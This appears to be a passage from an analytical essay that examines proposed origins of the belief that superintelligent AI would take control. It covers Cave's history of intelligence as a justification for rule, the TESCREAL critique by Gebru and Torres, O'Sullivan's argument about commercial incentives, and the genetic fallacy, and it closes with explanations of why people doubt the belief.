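All three writers rely on their impressions of people they have met or read. The philosopher Stephen Cave mentions a study that comes closer to a test, which found that people who work in computer science put more emphasis on brilliance than people in fields such as psychology. This supports the idea that AI researchers come from a profession that admires raw intellect. But people can think that brilliance matters in their own field without thinking that it lets someone take over a country.

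Rao's mechanism predicts that the belief will be strongest among people who credit their own success to cleverness. None of the three measured this. The surveys offer only rough evidence, but they don't support a simple version of the theory. Academics owe their careers to intellect at least as much as company researchers do, yet in interviews they were more sceptical that AI research would lead to explosive growth. Most American adults also think AI could become too advanced to control, and they can't all have an inflated view of their own intelligence. The theory may still be right about some prominent believers.

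### Intelligence as a licence to rule

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, looks for the cause of the belief in political history. Plato made the radical proposal that philosophers should be kings. Aristotle used differences in reasoning ability to defend existing arrangements, in which free men ruled over slaves and women, and humans over animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified authority more by divine or inherited right than by reasoning ability. Cave thinks Aristotle's argument became attractive again when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with men of talent, and when colonial powers wanted to justify conquest.

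Psychologists later used intelligence tests to support the argument with numbers. Lewis Terman, who published a revision of Binet's test in 1916, predicted that researchers would find large racial differences in general intelligence. Carl Brigham used the US Army's wartime tests to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. According to Cave, Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

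Cave argues that people who grow up with the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters will understandably fear that intelligent machines will enslave them. He uses the same idea to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are affluent white men. In his account, these men have the most to lose because their claim to superior intelligence has long justified their position. If machines became more intelligent than they are, they would have to give up either that position or the idea that justified it.

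Cave's historical argument is convincing and rests on documents and the work of other historians. The extension to present-day fears is a hypothesis, and Cave mostly presents it as one. It also links two different claims. Aristotle thought that the more rational ought to rule, whereas people who think intelligence is decisive expect the more intelligent to rule whether or not they ought to, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares consider a catastrophe. Someone could easily move from the first claim to the second, but Cave needs evidence that writers on AI did so.

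His examples from fiction are mixed. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word, are manufactured workers, and their uprising is more like a slave revolt than a takeover by superior minds. H. G. Wells's Martians fit much better, because they are far more intelligent than people and treat them much as Europeans had treated the people they colonised. (The Martians then die of bacterial infections, which is awkward for the view that intelligence is decisive.)

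The fear may also have come from comparing species. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's fears as evolutionary in their simplest form, and reports that he sometimes mentions how differently people and gorillas have fared. Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in a newspaper letter of 1863, six years before Galton published *Hereditary Genius*. Butler was then farming sheep in colonial New Zealand, so colonial ideas may also have influenced him, but his argument was about evolution.

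Cave suggests that people outside the elite may worry less about superintelligence because people who claim to be superior already oppress them. The available polling doesn't obviously support this, since fear of AI is common among American adults in general. A better test would ask people whether they fear the machine's intelligence or something else about it, and compare the answers by sex and wealth. Crawford's observation also has a simpler explanation. Affluent white men are prominent in most debates about technology, and also among people who dismiss the danger.

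### From eugenics to the AI companies

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They treat transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a connected bundle of ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper distinguishes an earlier wave of eugenics, based on controlling who had children, from a later one based on technologies such as genetic engineering.

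Some of the links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Seen & Unseen, which calls transhumanism eugenics in a new guise, points to his role in its history. The New Yorker reports that Bostrom encountered the ideas behind *Superintelligence* about two decades before the book, when he became a transhumanist. The book discusses selecting embryos to raise human intelligence.

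But a personal connection doesn't show which ideas someone adopted. Huxley's friend J. B. S. Haldane, whom many transhumanists see as a forerunner, rejected the authoritarian side of eugenics, and most transhumanists today oppose state control over who has children. Wanting people to be more intelligent is also different from thinking that intelligence determines who has power.

Critics of the TESCREAL idea mostly object to grouping the ideologies together. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the term can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, but criticizes Torres for seldom separating what people believe from the premises behind those beliefs. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that you can discredit anything by grouping it with enough bad things, as people do when they smear moderate Muslims. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*,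 a writer gives his impression, based on people he has dealt with, that abstract arguments about people in the far future don't guide daily decisions in Silicon Valley.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) offer a more sympathetic criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They agree that any definition of intelligence contains judgements about what is valuable, but warn that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. For example, OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. It would be hard to trace both to the same idea of human worth.

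There is no known evidence that eugenics started the belief that intelligence is decisive, though it may have shaped what some later believers wanted from AI. If the belief had come from eugenics through transhumanism, we would expect those movements to have influenced its earliest supporters. But Turing, Good and Vinge came before most of the movements in the TESCREAL bundle, and their documented influences are Butler, one another and science fiction. Gebru and Torres also mainly explain why people want to build AGI. Someone could want AGI for the reasons they describe, and expect it to be useful, without believing that its intelligence would be decisive.

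### A story that pays

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argued that the companies building AI gain from the story of superintelligence. A company that claims to be creating humanity's last invention, he wrote, can attract huge investments without a clear path to profit. If the invention is dangerous and only a few people understand it, those people seem to be the ones who should be in charge. Governments then concentrate on hypothetical future systems and neglect present harms, such as the use of software to monitor warehouse workers.

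O'Sullivan's evidence includes Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI and the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company was about profit and had never been about saving humanity.

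The episode is good evidence that money and loyalty can defeat a board's formal authority, but weaker evidence of what anyone believed. Some employees may have thought that losing Altman would ruin the company's mission, and others may have been thinking of their shares. O'Sullivan's account of the idea's history is also less reliable than his account of the money. He says von Neumann foresaw machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's recollection doesn't include this. He also places Yudkowsky's institute in the 1980s and 1990s, although it began in 2000.

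Good, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky had no AI company to promote when they wrote, so commercial interest can't explain where the belief came from. It may explain why the belief spread, even if everyone who promoted it was sincere. Founders who expect to build something world-changing may raise more money than those with modest expectations, and then use it to hire people who agree with them. O'Sullivan adds that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement paid for research on the subject and helped it reach governments.

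Many believers in the AI industry don't oppose slowing it down, though we would expect them to if self-interest were the main cause of their belief. Amodei has asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and has proposed a law that would limit their speed. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

The usual reply is that warnings about a product can also serve as advertising for it. Religion News Service quotes the writer Adam Becker, who says that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve all our problems. He thinks this is true even of the sincere ones. His argument has some merit, because an investor who hears that a product might end the world also hears that it is extremely powerful.

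One way to judge the reply is to ask what people stand to lose by giving the warning. An executive who says that his next model may be dangerously powerful loses little. Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit is harder to interpret, because the limit would reduce Anthropic's sales but might also stop rivals from overtaking it. If a ban on building superintelligence passed, its supporters would have nothing to advertise. Becker could be right that such campaigners accidentally help the companies, but that wouldn't explain why the campaigners hold the belief.

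### When origins matter

Suppose a fortune-teller tells a man that a local bridge is about to collapse. His neighbours would be wrong to conclude that the bridge is safe, because it may have a cracked beam that nobody has noticed. Their mistake would be the *genetic fallacy*, judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. But the man's fear gives them no reason to avoid the bridge, since the fortune-teller would have said the same about a sound one.

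An engineer's warning is different because it depends on the state of the bridge. Suppose she would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the bridge were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were safe. Her warning would then multiply the odds of danger by nine. If her firm stood to get the repair contract, the figures might be 95% and 60%, and her warning would multiply the odds by only about 1.6. Her motive makes her warning weaker evidence, but it does not affect her photographs of the cracked beam.

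Learning about Good's motives doesn't make his argument for an intelligence explosion any stronger or weaker. But the origins of the belief matter when we rely on people's judgement rather than their arguments, for instance because many of them agree or because they have seen systems that we haven't.

Some explanations describe the social and political conditions in which a belief spreads, without trying to show that the belief is unreasonable. *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier, 2025) discusses such explanations, and O'Sullivan's account is largely of this kind. Rao's account, if correct, would give more reason to doubt that intelligence is decisive, because vain people would overrate cleverness however much it mattered.

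Cegłowski defends judging a belief partly by the people who hold it, which he calls the outside view. He imagines visitors in strange robes who argue that a UFO is coming. You may not be able to find the flaw in their argument, but everything about them suggests a cult. Taking the outside view is sensible when you can't check the arguments and people like these visitors are usually wrong.

An example from the start of Cegłowski's own talk shows the limits of this advice. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. An outsider would have seen brilliant people in an isolated compound who worried about the end of the world and said they could destroy a city with a single bomb. They were right about the bomb, and their calculations showed that the atmosphere was safe, but nobody could have distinguished the real danger from the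 unfounded one by studying the physicists. MIRI's reply to the talk, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), addresses the arguments about machines separately from the way people conduct the debate.

### Explaining the doubters

Believers explain doubt in similar ways. Rao complains that they attribute it to a lack of vision. Yudkowsky and others blame pride, film stereotypes of clever people, and never having met a much stronger opponent. Mr Humman in the chess parable shows the pride, and the grandmaster who can't get a date in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is one of the stereotypes.

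Vanity might make someone deny that a machine could outthink them, but many doubters, including Kelly and Grace, don't deny this and question only how much difference it would make. If vanity also makes clever people overrate intelligence, it predicts belief and doubt equally well. Testing these explanations would require measuring vanity and belief in the same people.

Films have the same problem, since the helpless genius and the machine that turns on its makers are both familiar characters. Cave mentions *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films as examples of a long-standing Western fear of such machines. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups one kind of film or the other and then ask how likely a superintelligence would be to take over. That would reveal any short-term effect, but not the effect of watching films for thirty years.

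If people doubt the belief only because they have never faced a much stronger opponent, then those who have lost to superhuman programs should find it easier to accept. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, and when he retired three years later he described AI as something nobody could defeat. But Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, later wrote a hopeful book about people and machines working together. Two players' reactions don't settle the question, and most doubters already accept what both players learned, that the more skilful side wins when both start with the same resources.

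Field offers survey data for the suggestion that sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments, but the data support it only weakly. Financial interest could also explain doubt, since a company that sells AI to hospitals may do better if its customers think of the product as ordinary software.

### Archives and impressions

Cave, and Gebru and Torres, have the strongest documentary evidence, but it concerns the history of intelligence and eugenics more than the minds of people who now expect superintelligence to take control. Geraci works from published books, which show what their authors wrote but not what caused them to believe it. O'Sullivan points to investments and public events but infers the motives behind them. Carrico interprets other people's language, while Cegłowski, Rao and Elkus mostly generalise from personal experience and anecdotes. Yudkowsky's explanations of why people doubt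 the belief also rest on his impressions, and he presents some of them through a fictional character.

The survey interviews don't fill this gap, because they mainly covered what people expect from AI and why. A historian could ask believers and doubters when they formed their views and what they were reading at the time, then compare their answers with their writing from that period. This is practical for the older believers, since Yudkowsky and many of the others argued on public mailing lists whose archives still exist.
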